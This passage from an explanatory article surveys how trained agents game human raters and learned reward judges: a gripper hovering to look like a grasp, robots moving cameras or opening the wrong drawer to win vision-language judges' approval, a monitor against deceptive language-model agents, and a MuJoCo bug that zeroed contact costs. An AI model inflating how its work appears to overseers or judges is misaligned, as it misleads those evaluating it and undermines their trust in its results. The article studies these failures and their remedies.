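Lang and colleagues also prove that deceptive inflation is one of only two ways this training can go wrong. The other is *overjustification*, in which the agent reduces the rater's underestimation but does worse at the task, for example by filling the log with unwanted detail to show that an installation worked. The proof uses the identity $J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, where $\bar E^-$ is the average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to a worse one that looks better raises the left side. The right side must rise too, so overestimation goes up, underestimation goes down, or both.

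The theory assumes that the rater averages over complete histories of the world. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly which policy had produced a clip would not be misled. For example, if the rater knew that the hand always hovered, they would give it no credit however good it looked. But raters rarely know this much about a policy that is still changing.

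### Using what the rater believed

If a designer knows what raters can see and what they infer from it, a learning program can take this into account. Lang and colleagues tested this approach with simulated raters in four small cases. The adjusted program found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the software example with the numbers used above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's choices can't show how much the user dislikes the suppression.

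Lang and Forré replace complete histories with *features*, such as "the hand is holding the object". Suppose a rater approves of a clip because they mistakenly think it shows a grasp. Standard training credits the approval to what the hand did, whereas their proposal credits it to holding the object, so the policy gets no reward for hovering without holding it.

The method needs a model of the rater's beliefs and a way to compute which features were really present. A program that could detect whether the gripper was holding the object could reward that directly, without raters, so the gripper illustrates the method better than it would test it. The method would be more useful where people's values are unknown, though feedback may still leave some values undetermined. If no clip ever leads a rater to believe that the hand is merely in front of the object, how the rater would value that can't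 be inferred from the answers. Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears and suggest building approximate belief models from large pretrained networks, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models need someone to list the possible beliefs in advance, which is impractical for open-ended tasks. They train a second model, a monitor, to examine the agent's full record and point out deception, while a separate verifier checks the monitor's claims and penalises the agent. In their tests on language-model agents, this reduced deception more than the alternatives they compared. A simulated gripper's full record would include the object's position, but a real robot's record contains only what its sensors picked up, so a monitor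 could miss the same things as the rater.

Human feedback can also be wrong because people mispredict the later consequences of what an AI system does for them, a weakness that *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes from partial observation. The gripper's raters instead misjudged what was happening at the time, although a few more seconds of video might have corrected them.

### Whether the gripper deceived anyone

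The hand's position made the raters wrongly believe it was grasping the object. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether deception requires intent.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as regularly causing false beliefs while pursuing "some outcome other than the truth". Lang and colleagues base deceptive inflation on this definition. Lang's co-author Scott Emmons explained the choice in an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. The definition is deliberately "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes", so it covers behaviour learned by trial and error. A survey also called *AI Deception* (2025) takes its definition from the study of animal signals, where a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes can count as deceptive without planning to mislead birds.

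Emmons's example of an innocent false belief is a robot that opens a refrigerator door and somehow convinces its owner that it has cleaned the whole house. One such accident doesn't seem enough to count as deception. The term fits better if the owner's approval then trains the robot to keep opening the door, because the false belief now explains why the behaviour persists. The gripper resembles the second case, because its training rewarded approval and hovering won approval by looking like a grasp.

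Other researchers define deception as intentional, and nothing published about the gripper meets that definition. The policy did not need to represent the camera, the raters or their beliefs, just as the Roomba's network could learn to reverse without representing its bumper. There is therefore no support for saying that the policy "tried to deceive" the raters, but it is fair to say that it "deceived" them if the word refers to the effect on the raters and to the training that selected that effect.

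Filan pointed out to Emmons that, under the paper's definition, the same robot can be deceptive or not depending on how well the human forms beliefs. A hand hovering 20 cm in front of an object deceives a rater who has only the plain video, but the same movement is just a failed grasp if the white lines let the rater see the gap.

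## Robots rewarded by models that judge camera images

A trained model can replace the people who watched the simulated gripper by computing a reward from the camera images. This makes long training runs practical, but a policy can learn to produce images that the model wrongly accepts. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CriticHack* with a robot arm whose task was to open a middle drawer. After training in simulation against such a model, the physical arm opened the middle drawer more often than before. But it also failed at the task and opened the drawer above in 24% of trials, up from 8%.

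### How a success classifier becomes a reward

The simplest such model is a success classifier. A person supplies camera images of the finished task and of failures, and a neural network learns to output the probability that an image $s$ shows success. The reward is often the logarithm of that probability:

$$r(s) = \log p(y = 1 \mid s).$$

This is 0 when the network is certain of success, about −0.7 at a probability of 50%, and −4.6 at 1%.

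The network's output is reliable only for images similar to its training examples, and even a small error rate can seriously disrupt early training of the robot. Suppose a classifier accepts 99% of successes and wrongly accepts 1% of failures, while an untrained robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, the classifier accepts 99 successes and 999 failures. About 91% of the accepted attempts are therefore failures, and training makes the robot more likely to repeat the actions that led to them.

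These errors often have a cause in the image, such as the arm covering the object, which the policy can learn to reproduce.

### Adding the policy's own images as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed retraining the classifier throughout the robot's training. In their method, VICE, a person supplies only examples of success. The program then repeats three steps:

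1. It runs the current policy and records what happens.
2. It trains the classifier to tell the success examples from these recordings, all of which count as failures.
3. It trains the policy against the updated classifier.

Suppose the policy learns to hold the arm over the object because this earns a high score. The recordings then contain many images of that pose, and none of the success examples look like them. The next round of classifier training therefore lowers their score, so the pose no longer earns a high reward.

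A good policy's real successes also get labelled as failures, which seems self-defeating. VICE handles this through the form of the classifier:

$$D(s, a) = \frac{p(s, a)}{p(s, a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $p$ is a learned score whose logarithm is the reward, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. When the policy's results look just like the success examples, the classifier's best output is $D = 1/2$. At that value, $p$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$ rather than zero, so real successes keep their reward.

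Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: moving a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a goal, and pushing an object with an arm. For comparison, they trained a fixed classifier on success examples and an equal number of states visited by a randomly acting policy. They also trained agents on the true signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs (lower is better).

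| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than the true signal on two tasks, probably because its score rises as the robot approaches the goal, while the true signal gives no guidance until the robot arrives.

With the fixed classifier, the ant made almost no progress from its starting point 3 metres from the goal. It may have found positions that the classifier wrongly accepted, or the classifier's output may have varied too little to guide it. The final distances fit both explanations. The ant's classifier used joint angles and coordinates instead of images, so only the maze and pusher experiments tested image classifiers.

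### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

A year later, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a physical arm in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, using only 80 images of successful outcomes per task. They needed fewer examples because a person labeled a few of the robot's own images during training.

At fixed intervals, the program picks the image with the highest success score since the last query and requests a label for whether it shows a success. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than querying the images the classifier is least sure of, a more common approach in machine learning, because the classifier doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. The policy is trained to seek high scores, so the harmful errors are failures that score highly, and querying the top-scoring image is likely to find one.

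If the person answers "yes", the image joins the success examples. When the queries are combined with VICE, a "no" changes nothing, because VICE already treats the image as a failure. The queries then help mainly by identifying real successes that don't resemble the original 80 images. In a simpler version without VICE, a "no" adds the image to the classifier's failure examples.

The arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. Each success rate below comes from ten trials.

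| Task | Queries | Robot time | Fixed classifier | VICE only | Queries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 90 minutes | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Singh and colleagues attribute such failures of fixed classifiers to exploitation. Their results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the paper doesn't report the scores the classifier gave the failed runs.

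A clearer comparison in the paper did not involve a classifier. The researchers also trained the arm on the cloth task with a reward based only on the distance between its gripper and a target position. The gripper moved in a straight line to the target, which maximised the reward but did not drape the cloth over the box.

People answering queries see the same camera images as the classifier, so they would not catch a false grasp that also looks real to them.

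### Judges that follow a written instruction

Each new task needs its own success classifier. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, is more general. It can take a video and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and score how well the robot did.

These models still make mistakes that a person would easily notice. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind robotics model. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) notes that scores can change with the camera's viewpoint, or when something blocks the view, even if the state of the task is the same.

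Those are ordinary classifier errors. An agent can exploit them, but to show that one has, researchers need evidence that training made the misjudged outcome more common, or raised the score without raising the actual success rate.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a case in simulation in which a policy was trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The paper proposes fixing this by using demonstrations to improve the model's prompt.

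*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study covering 40 tasks, six of them on a physical robot. Each robot started from random behaviour and received no reward except the judge's. The study compared "perceived success", the highest progress the judge reported, with the true reward. When GPT-5 and Gemini models were the judges, many of the failed tasks had high perceived success but true success near zero. The judges sometimes mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, or a nearby gripper for a grasp. The robots learned to move the camera or the objects into positions that made the judges confidently report success.

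To address this, the researchers trained a new judge, SOLE-R1, which describes what has changed in the video before estimating progress. Its training data include failed attempts, which the researchers made by inserting random actions into successful ones. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. The researchers also reviewed 100 recordings by hand. Reporting a success that hadn't happened was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's. These percentages come from small samples, and each physical task had only one training run.

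Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, compared two reward models on a physical robot arm, RoboReward and their own Robometer. The arm began with a 20% success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table. After about 40 minutes of practice, it reached 55% with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, the success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose to 70% with Robometer. Liang and colleagues explain that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

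### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues then tested Robometer for this kind of mistake. In their simulation, the robot was instructed to open the middle drawer when the drawer above it was already partly open. At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it opened the upper drawer further instead, which they call a wrong-object failure.

Robometer received eight frames from each attempt and returned a probability of success, which served as the reward. Over five training runs, its average score rose by 0.14 from a starting point of 0.32. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. When the reward instead came from the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, an increase small enough to be chance. The two sets of runs differed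 only in their reward, so Robometer's scores caused the increase in wrong-object failures.

The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm without further training. The starting policy and each of the rewards had 120 trials.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
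| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The 14-point difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the simulator's record has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The exploitation happened during simulated training, but Robometer made the same error on real video. On the physical arm, it gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all of that policy's trials.

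The last row of the table shows the remedy. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object not named in the instruction back where it started, renders the frames again and has Robometer score the new frames. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, that drawer now appears as it did at the start, so the attempt gets little reward. Wrong-object failures still increased when the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

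Withholding the reward whenever another drawer moved was simpler but didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Re-rendering avoids this problem but requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't score practice on a real robot. It also wouldn't detect a false success involving the named object, such as a drawer that only looks open.

Another common remedy is a stricter threshold. *VLAW* (2026) used a judge that too often answered "yes" when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only when the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the false successes. This helps when false successes score lower than real ones, but wrong-object failures don't always score lower. In one set of experiments by Luo and colleagues, 89% of wrong-object failures scored above 0.6, compared with 73% of real successes.

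### Why accuracy on a fixed set missed the fault

Before training, Robometer appeared accurate. A common test is to pick one success and one failure at random and ask how often the success scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5, and Robometer scored 0.850 on 512 attempts by the starting policy. These comprised 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, most of which had made little progress. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure:

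$$0.850 \approx \frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914.$$

Robometer performed close to chance when distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures. It easily distinguished successes from the other failures, which were so numerous that they hid this weakness.

Training changes these proportions. If a penalty keeps the new policy close to the original policy $\pi_0$, the best policy makes each possible attempt $\tau$ more or less probable according to its reward:

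$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. In the early stages, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for everything it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which means that the other failures averaged about 0.18.

If every attempt gets the average score for its outcome and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, and reduces other failures from 69% to 47%. The real training runs ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures. Both increased as low-scoring failures became less common, even though Robometer scored real successes slightly higher on average than wrong-object failures.

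If wrong-object failures made up a third of all failures instead of a sixth, Robometer's overall test result would fall from 0.85 to about 0.78, even if it distinguished each kind of failure as well as before. If training eliminated the other failures entirely, the result would be 0.54, because the policy would no longer produce the failures that Robometer recognises well.

Luo and colleagues also showed that the same judge can be safe or exploitable depending on where objects are placed. In a second simulated task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block next to a similar-looking decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the decoy was in that position, but eliminated them when the researchers swapped the cubes. They had predicted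 both results from the starting policy's scores.

A fixed test set can also lack the relevant images altogether. If a policy learns to block the camera with its arm in a way that no robot in the test set did, the test result doesn't show how the judge will score the resulting images.

### When the images are predictions

Some policies train on video generated by a world model, a network that predicts the next frames from the current ones and the robot's planned action. This avoids wear on a real arm. A false success can occur if the judge misreads a frame or if the frame shows something that would not really have happened.

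*MiraBench* (2026) describes a case in which the video model Wan2.2 was given a description of a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but generated a video of a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data consisting mainly of successes. No policy was exploiting the model, so this was an ordinary error rather than a case of gaming. According to *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), such video models have particular trouble with near misses, where a small error in the robot's action causes it to fail.

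Training gives a policy an incentive to exploit such errors, as *WoVR* (2026) warns, but the evidence that policies do so is less direct than in the drawer experiment. *DexWAC* (2026) trained policies for dexterous manipulation in a world model adapted with only 50 recorded attempts per task. After 500 updates, average success had risen only from 65.5% to 67.75%. The paper suggests that longer training may increasingly favour imagined outcomes that are physically impossible, which is plausible but wasn't measured. It found the problem especially pronounced when the program generated several possible actions and chose the one with the highest predicted score, since an action can score highest because the model overestimated it.

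In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from an imperfect world model still raised the average success rate on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

The main remedy, as in VICE, is to keep updating the model with data from the policy's own behavior. A fixed simulator fails most often in states that the changed policy visits, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). *World-VLA-Loop* runs each updated policy, adds the recordings to the world model's training data and then trains the policy again. *WMPO* (2025) also adapts its world model with the policy's real attempts. VICE counts everything the policy does as a failure, whereas recordings of real attempts can show the world model which actions succeeded.

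Adding failures to a model's training data can make it too pessimistic. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding a policy's recent failures reduced over-optimistic predictions by 12.4 percentage points, but also lowered the predicted value of actions that succeeded. A model that always predicts failure is never over-optimistic, but a policy can't learn from it. The paper therefore recommends measuring both how optimistic a model is and how well it separates success from failure.

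### Whether better judges will remove the problem

Judges are improving, and the comparisons partly support the expectation that exploitation will disappear as they do. Replacing RoboReward with Robometer raised success on the bowl task from 55% to 85%, and robots rewarded by SOLE-R1 succeeded on more than three times as many tasks as those rewarded by GPT-5. The GPT-5 and Gemini models in the SOLE-R1 study are no longer the newest, so current general-purpose models may also do better.

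Robometer was the better judge in Liang and colleagues' comparison, but training against it still tripled wrong-object failures on Luo and colleagues' physical arm. In the simulated drawer task, the rate of wrong-object failures was 26% with a version of RoboReward and 25% with Robometer.

Robometer's developers had tried to prevent a similar mistake by training it to give no credit to videos paired with the wrong instruction. When they showed it two videos of different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. But that test used a different output of the model from the one that rewarded the drawer policy, and two different tasks are easier to tell apart than two neighbouring drawers. Luo and colleagues recommend training judges on examples of the right action performed on the wrong object. This would probably fix the drawer error, but a policy could still exploit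 errors that the training examples didn't cover.

A stricter judge can also give scores that are too low or too flat to guide learning, which was the usual reason robots failed with SOLE-R1. Training SOLE-R1 without realistic failures made it easier to exploit, while removing its written reasoning mostly made its scores less informative. The SOLE-R1 paper still recommends monitoring and external safety measures, because a policy can exploit the remaining errors.

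Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge is safe to train against. Training can make a rare error more common if it scores higher than what the policy usually does, and may eliminate a common error that scores low. Luo and colleagues used this to design a check that can be run before training. A person or a simulator labels 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, and the judge scores them. If a harmful outcome scores higher on average than the outcomes it could replace, training will probably make it more common.

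The check gave the right answer in all nine simulated studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. It also needs fewer attempts than a single training run, which used 5,040. But it only covers outcomes that the starting policy already produces and that someone has thought to label, so it would not catch a robot that learned to block the camera halfway through training.

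## The simulator fault that set contact-force costs to zero

In two standard simulated walking tasks, a software update caused a contact-force reading to stay at zero in every state, however hard the robot hit the ground. A penalty meant to discourage hard impacts therefore had no effect. Robometer, by contrast, misjudged particular scenes, such as those in which the wrong drawer was open.

The tasks, Ant and Humanoid, come from OpenAI Gym, a library for testing reinforcement learning algorithms, now continued as Gymnasium. Ant is a four-legged robot and Humanoid a two-legged one. Each earns reward for staying up and moving forward, minus a cost for large motor commands and another for large contact forces. A separate program, MuJoCo, simulates the physics. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, says in its announcement *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* that hundreds and perhaps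 thousands of academic papers have used the library's MuJoCo tasks.

### A routine that stopped running

MuJoCo stores the external forces on a robot in an array called `cfrc_ext`. Each part of the robot has six numbers, three for force and three for torque. Ant and Humanoid both have 13 parts, and the fixed world has another six numbers, so the array has $14 \times 6 = 84$ numbers. When Ant puts a foot down, the numbers for that lower leg should become nonzero.

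After MuJoCo computes the contact forces that keep the robot from sinking into the floor, a routine called `mj_rnePostConstraint` adds them up for each part and fills the array. Before version 2.0, MuJoCo called this routine by default. Version 2.0, released on 1 October 2018, calls it only when the robot model contains a force-related sensor that needs the results, according to the release notes on *mujoco.org*. Otherwise, users have to call it themselves. According to the same notes, simulation is up to 40% faster for large models, partly because the new version skips computations in some cases.

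Gym's code read `cfrc_ext` but did not call the routine that fills it, so the array kept its initial zeros. The physics still worked, and the floor pushed back on the robot's feet as before, so a video of the robot would have looked normal. MuJoCo's developers had documented the change, and Gym's code had been correct for the earlier version of MuJoCo. The fault arose only when someone ran that code with the newer version.

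In June 2019 a user reported the problem on Gym's GitHub bug tracker, under the title *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*. Ant's policy received 111 numbers at each step, and the last 84 were always zero, even when the robot was touching the ground. Another user found the same problem in Humanoid, where Gym's *Humanoid* documentation lists 84 of the 376 numbers as contact forces. The policies therefore got no contact information from these inputs, and the contact cost that Gym calculated from them for the reward was also zero.

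The clearest test came later, when JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran Ant with random actions for 10 million steps under MuJoCo 2.1.0 and never got a non-zero contact reading. Under version 1.5, a run of a million steps produced non-zero values in 54 of the 84 entries. The other 30, which belonged to the fixed world and the four leg segments next to the torso, stayed at zero. Some zeros were therefore normal, so someone who checked only part of the array could easily have missed the fault.

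### How large the missing penalty was

Ant's contact cost at each step is

$$\hat c_{\text{Ant}} = 5 \times 10^{-4} \sum_{i=1}^{84} \bigl[\mathrm{clip}(F_i, -1, 1)\bigr]^2,$$

where $F_i$ is one entry of `cfrc_ext`. The clipping replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below −1 with −1. Gymnasium's *Ant* page gives the weight and the range. Each squared entry is at most 1, so the cost can't exceed $84 \times 5 \times 10^{-4} = 0.042$ per step. If only the 54 entries that moved in the test can ever be non-zero, the maximum is 0.027.

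Humanoid's cost has a much smaller weight but does not clip the individual forces:

$$\hat c_{\text{Humanoid}} = \min\Bigl(10,\; 5 \times 10^{-7} \sum_{i=1}^{84} F_i^2\Bigr).$$

This is the formula in the older Gym documentation, where the cap of 10 applies after the weighting. The formula on Gymnasium's *Humanoid* page applies the cap to the sum of squares before the weighting, which would limit the cost to a negligible 0.000005 per step. But the list of settings on that page describes the cap as applying to the contact cost itself, as in the older formula.

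The other reward terms show how much these costs could matter. In the table, $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, and the control cost is the penalty for large motor commands.

| Reward per step | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Staying up | 1 | 5 |
| Moving forward | $v$ | $1.25v$ |
| Largest control cost | −4 | −0.27 |
| Largest contact cost | −0.042 | −10 |

For Ant, the missing penalty was tiny. Its maximum was 42 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps, which a speed increase of 0.042 metres per second would cancel. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of a faster reimplementation of the tasks, lists a reward threshold of 6,000 points for Ant, so the maximum penalty is 0.7% of a good score.

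This also limits how far the fault could move the best policy from the designer's goal. If the policy that scores highest without the contact cost were scored again with the cost included, it would fall short of the best possible score by at most 42 points per episode, because the cost can't separate two policies by more than that. The policies that score highest with and without the cost could still walk differently, since a very small penalty can determine which of two almost equally fast gaits training selects.

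The working sensor was also a poor measure of impact. Gymnasium's figures put Ant's weight at 911 grams, or about 8.9 newtons. When it stands still with its weight spread evenly, each foot carries about 2.2 newtons, which already exceeds the clipping limit. Counting only vertical forces, the contact cost per step is 0.002 for standing still on four feet and 0.0005 for landing on one foot with a force of 100 newtons. The clipped cost depends more on how many body parts are touching something than on how hard they hit it, so restoring it gives a policy little incentive to land gently.

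Humanoid's contact cost does rise with the strength of an impact. For a body of 40 kilograms, a round number chosen for illustration, standing on one foot puts about 392 newtons on that foot, and the vertical force alone adds 0.08 to the cost at each step. Doubling the force quadruples the cost, so a landing at 785 newtons adds 0.31. At about 3,200 newtons the contact cost cancels the whole reward for staying up, and at about 4,500 it reaches the cap.

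The fault could therefore have changed Humanoid's behaviour more than Ant's, but only if the robot often landed hard. The penalty for ordinary standing and walking forces is small compared with the 5 points per step for staying up. A policy that learned to run with heavy, stamping steps would have gained much more from the missing penalty.

### The missing inputs

Losing the contact readings may have mattered more for Ant than losing the penalty, because the readings made up three-quarters of its policy's inputs. Without them, the policy has to infer whether a foot has touched the ground from the positions and speeds of Ant's joints. One user in the GitHub thread suggested that the fault might make the tasks harder for this reason.

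The maintainers later took the opposite view. In version 4 of Ant, they left contact forces out of both the inputs and the reward unless a user asked for them, because an experiment had appeared to show worse performance with the forces included. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of another GitHub report, explains that the experiment was flawed because the two versions of the task also had different reward functions. Only the version with contact forces subtracted the contact cost.

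A robot that moved identically would therefore have scored lower with contact forces. In December 2022 the maintainer Rodrigo de Lazcano accepted the criticism, called the original justification wrong and promised new experiments.

However, the difference in scoring can account for at most 42 points per episode between two identical Ant policies, so anything beyond that would have to come from a difference in what the robots learned. To find the cause, an experimenter would need four sets of training runs, covering every combination of contact readings on or off as inputs and contact cost on or off in the reward. The experimenter could then score all four sets of policies with the same formula.

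In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation reports that the contact cost had always been zero and that Gymnasium now calculates it correctly. It gives no figures for the effect on training and refers readers to GitHub discussions instead. Any estimate of how much the fault affected behaviour therefore depends on the arithmetic above, which suggests that it could have had little effect through Ant's reward and a larger one through Humanoid's.

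### A constraint that always appears satisfied

Ant and Humanoid subtract the contact cost from the reward with a fixed weight. The same zero reading would do more damage in a constrained problem, where the designer sets a limit on the cost and training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce it.

Suppose a designer removes the contact cost from Ant's reward and limits its total to 10 per episode, ignoring discounting. The multiplier starts at 1, with a step size of 0.01. With the faulty reading, the measured total is always zero, so the first update is

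$$\lambda \leftarrow 1 + 0.01\,(0 - 10) = 0.9.$$

The program trains the robot purely for speed from the start, because the multiplier $\lambda$ multiplies a cost of zero. $\lambda$ itself falls by 0.1 at every update and reaches zero after ten updates.

The training log would show a measured cost of 0, a limit of 10 and no violations. The falling multiplier would look like further evidence that the policy was meeting the limit. A stricter limit would not help. With a limit of zero, $\lambda$ would stay at 1 throughout training, but the penalty would still be zero.

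Two clues in the log point to a broken sensor rather than learned behavior. First, the cost is zero in the first episode, when the robot is still moving its legs at random and falling over. A robot that has learned to avoid a cost, or to avoid the sensor that measures it, usually has a record of higher costs from before it learned. Second, the total is lower than is physically possible. An Ant that stood still for a whole episode would register at least 2 on a working sensor from the vertical forces on its feet, so a total of exactly zero for a robot that spent the episode on the ground means the sensor is not working.

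A designer can check for this before training by running random actions and confirming that the cost sometimes rises above zero. JamesKCS ran essentially this test, which takes minutes. It would detect a sensor that never responds, but not one with partial coverage, like the Roomba's.

### Whether this was gaming

The simplest argument against calling this gaming is that `cfrc_ext` was zero whatever Ant or Humanoid did. Training with the faulty reading gave the same rewards as training with no contact cost. By contrast, the Roomba could avoid its penalty by reversing, and an evolved aircraft brake drove a force reading to zero through its own actions.

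There is also an argument that this was sensor gaming. If Humanoid can run slightly faster by slamming its feet down, and a working contact-force cost would have outweighed the gain, then a policy trained with the fault would learn to slam its feet and would get a higher score than it should. That would fit the definition. On this view, the coverage gap includes every state, and the policy gains its extra speed by using that gap.

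The first answer fits the evidence better. A robot that does harm because nothing penalises the harm is following an incomplete objective, and its incentives are the same whether the penalty was left out by accident or on purpose. If this counted as gaming, every policy trained under the fault would be gaming too, including those that happened to walk gently. The harm in the second answer is possible, but it depends on a faster, heavier gait that no one has documented.

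Researchers could look for that gait by training one set of policies with the working cost and another with the cost fixed at zero, using the same inputs and several random starting points for each. They would then measure the contact forces of both sets with the routine switched on. If the policies trained at zero cost hit the ground harder, that would show the fault had changed behaviour.

It would still not show that the policies had exploited the sensor as the Roomba did. Exploitation would require a fault that depended on the robot's behaviour. For example, if the array had stayed at zero only while Humanoid leaned to the left, and training had produced robots that leaned left, the lean would be evidence of exploitation.

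Researchers can also re-examine old policies, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. MuJoCo still calculated the contact forces during the faulty runs but did not report them by body part. Anyone who kept a trained policy can run it again, call `mj_rnePostConstraint` after each step and see how hard the agent was hitting the ground.

### How long the fault lasted

At first, a Gym maintainer in the 2019 thread saw no compelling reason to upgrade MuJoCo and proposed staying with a version below 2.0. Users could override the version requirement, and many evidently did. *Fix gym rewards by automatically evaluating cfrc_ext* is a change proposed on GitHub to mujoco-py, the package that connected Gym to MuJoCo. Its stated purpose was to prevent incorrect results when using MuJoCo 2, "which many people are doing in practice."

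Other users found their own fixes. In a second thread, GitHub's *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, one person shared code that gave the same rewards as MuJoCo 1.5 when the robot was in the same state, but warned that only the software versions used in a paper could guarantee a match with its results.

The advice to stay with an old version became harder to follow. MuJoCo originally required a licence, but version 2.1.0 removed the licence manager in October 2021, according to MuJoCo's changelog. OpenAI's *Releases* page for mujoco-py announced support for this free version, and new users who installed it also got the fault. When JamesKCS reported the fault again in February 2022, more than three years after the release of MuJoCo 2.0, the earlier reports were marked as closed. JamesKCS objected that this made little sense while the installation instructions still specified MuJoCo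 2.1.0.

Version 4 of the tasks brought the first lasting repair. It replaced mujoco-py with MuJoCo's own Python package, first released in March 2022, and De Lazcano wrote that the team had fixed the contact-force problem during this move. But the repaired readings were off by default in Ant. For Humanoid, Gymnasium's notes describe the contact cost as always zero in version 4 and as "removed". The older Gym documentation, however, states that version 4 no longer has the contact-force problem. Both can be true if version 4 filled the contact-force array again for the policy's inputs but did not subtract the cost from the reward.

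The different versions therefore gave these results:

| Version of the task | Contact readings as inputs | Contact cost in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, MuJoCo before 2.0 | Working | Working |
| 2 and 3, MuJoCo 2.0 or later | Always zero | Always zero |
| Ant 4, default settings | Absent | Absent |
| Ant 4, contact forces switched on | Working | Working |
| Humanoid 4 | Working | Always zero |
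| 5 | Working | Working |

The second row assumes that the user has not added a fix. Version 5, which came with Gymnasium 1.0.0, was the first to restore the contact cost by default in both tasks. In December 2022 the maintainers were still discussing whether version 5 was necessary. By then, users of up-to-date software had gone without the contact cost for more than four years unless they took special steps to restore it. The faulty combination still exists because the maintainers have kept versions 2 and 3 unchanged so that researchers can reproduce older work.

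Version 5 also makes this kind of fault easier to notice. It reports each part of the reward separately, so a contact cost that stays at zero is visible in the log. In the earlier software, the control cost entry sometimes contained the contact cost instead.

### What it means for published results

A paper that reports a score on "Ant-v2" without giving the MuJoCo version has not fully specified the task, because contact forces work in only some versions.

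In the 2019 thread, a user asked whether results obtained with MuJoCo 2.0 could still be trusted. Another replied that comparing them with results from earlier versions was pointless, but that comparisons between algorithms under the same version were as valid as any others. The first user agreed but worried that papers might show one algorithm beating another under MuJoCo 2.0 when the order would be reversed under 1.5.

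The missing cost alone is unlikely to cause such a reversal in Ant unless the algorithms score within 42 points of each other, but the missing inputs could. An algorithm that learns poorly from 84 extra numbers, many of them jumping between −1 and 1, would benefit from having them fixed at zero, while one that uses contact information well would lose an advantage. Neither researcher would have made a mistake in comparing the algorithms, but a conclusion drawn from the faulty simulator would apply to a robot without contact sensing.

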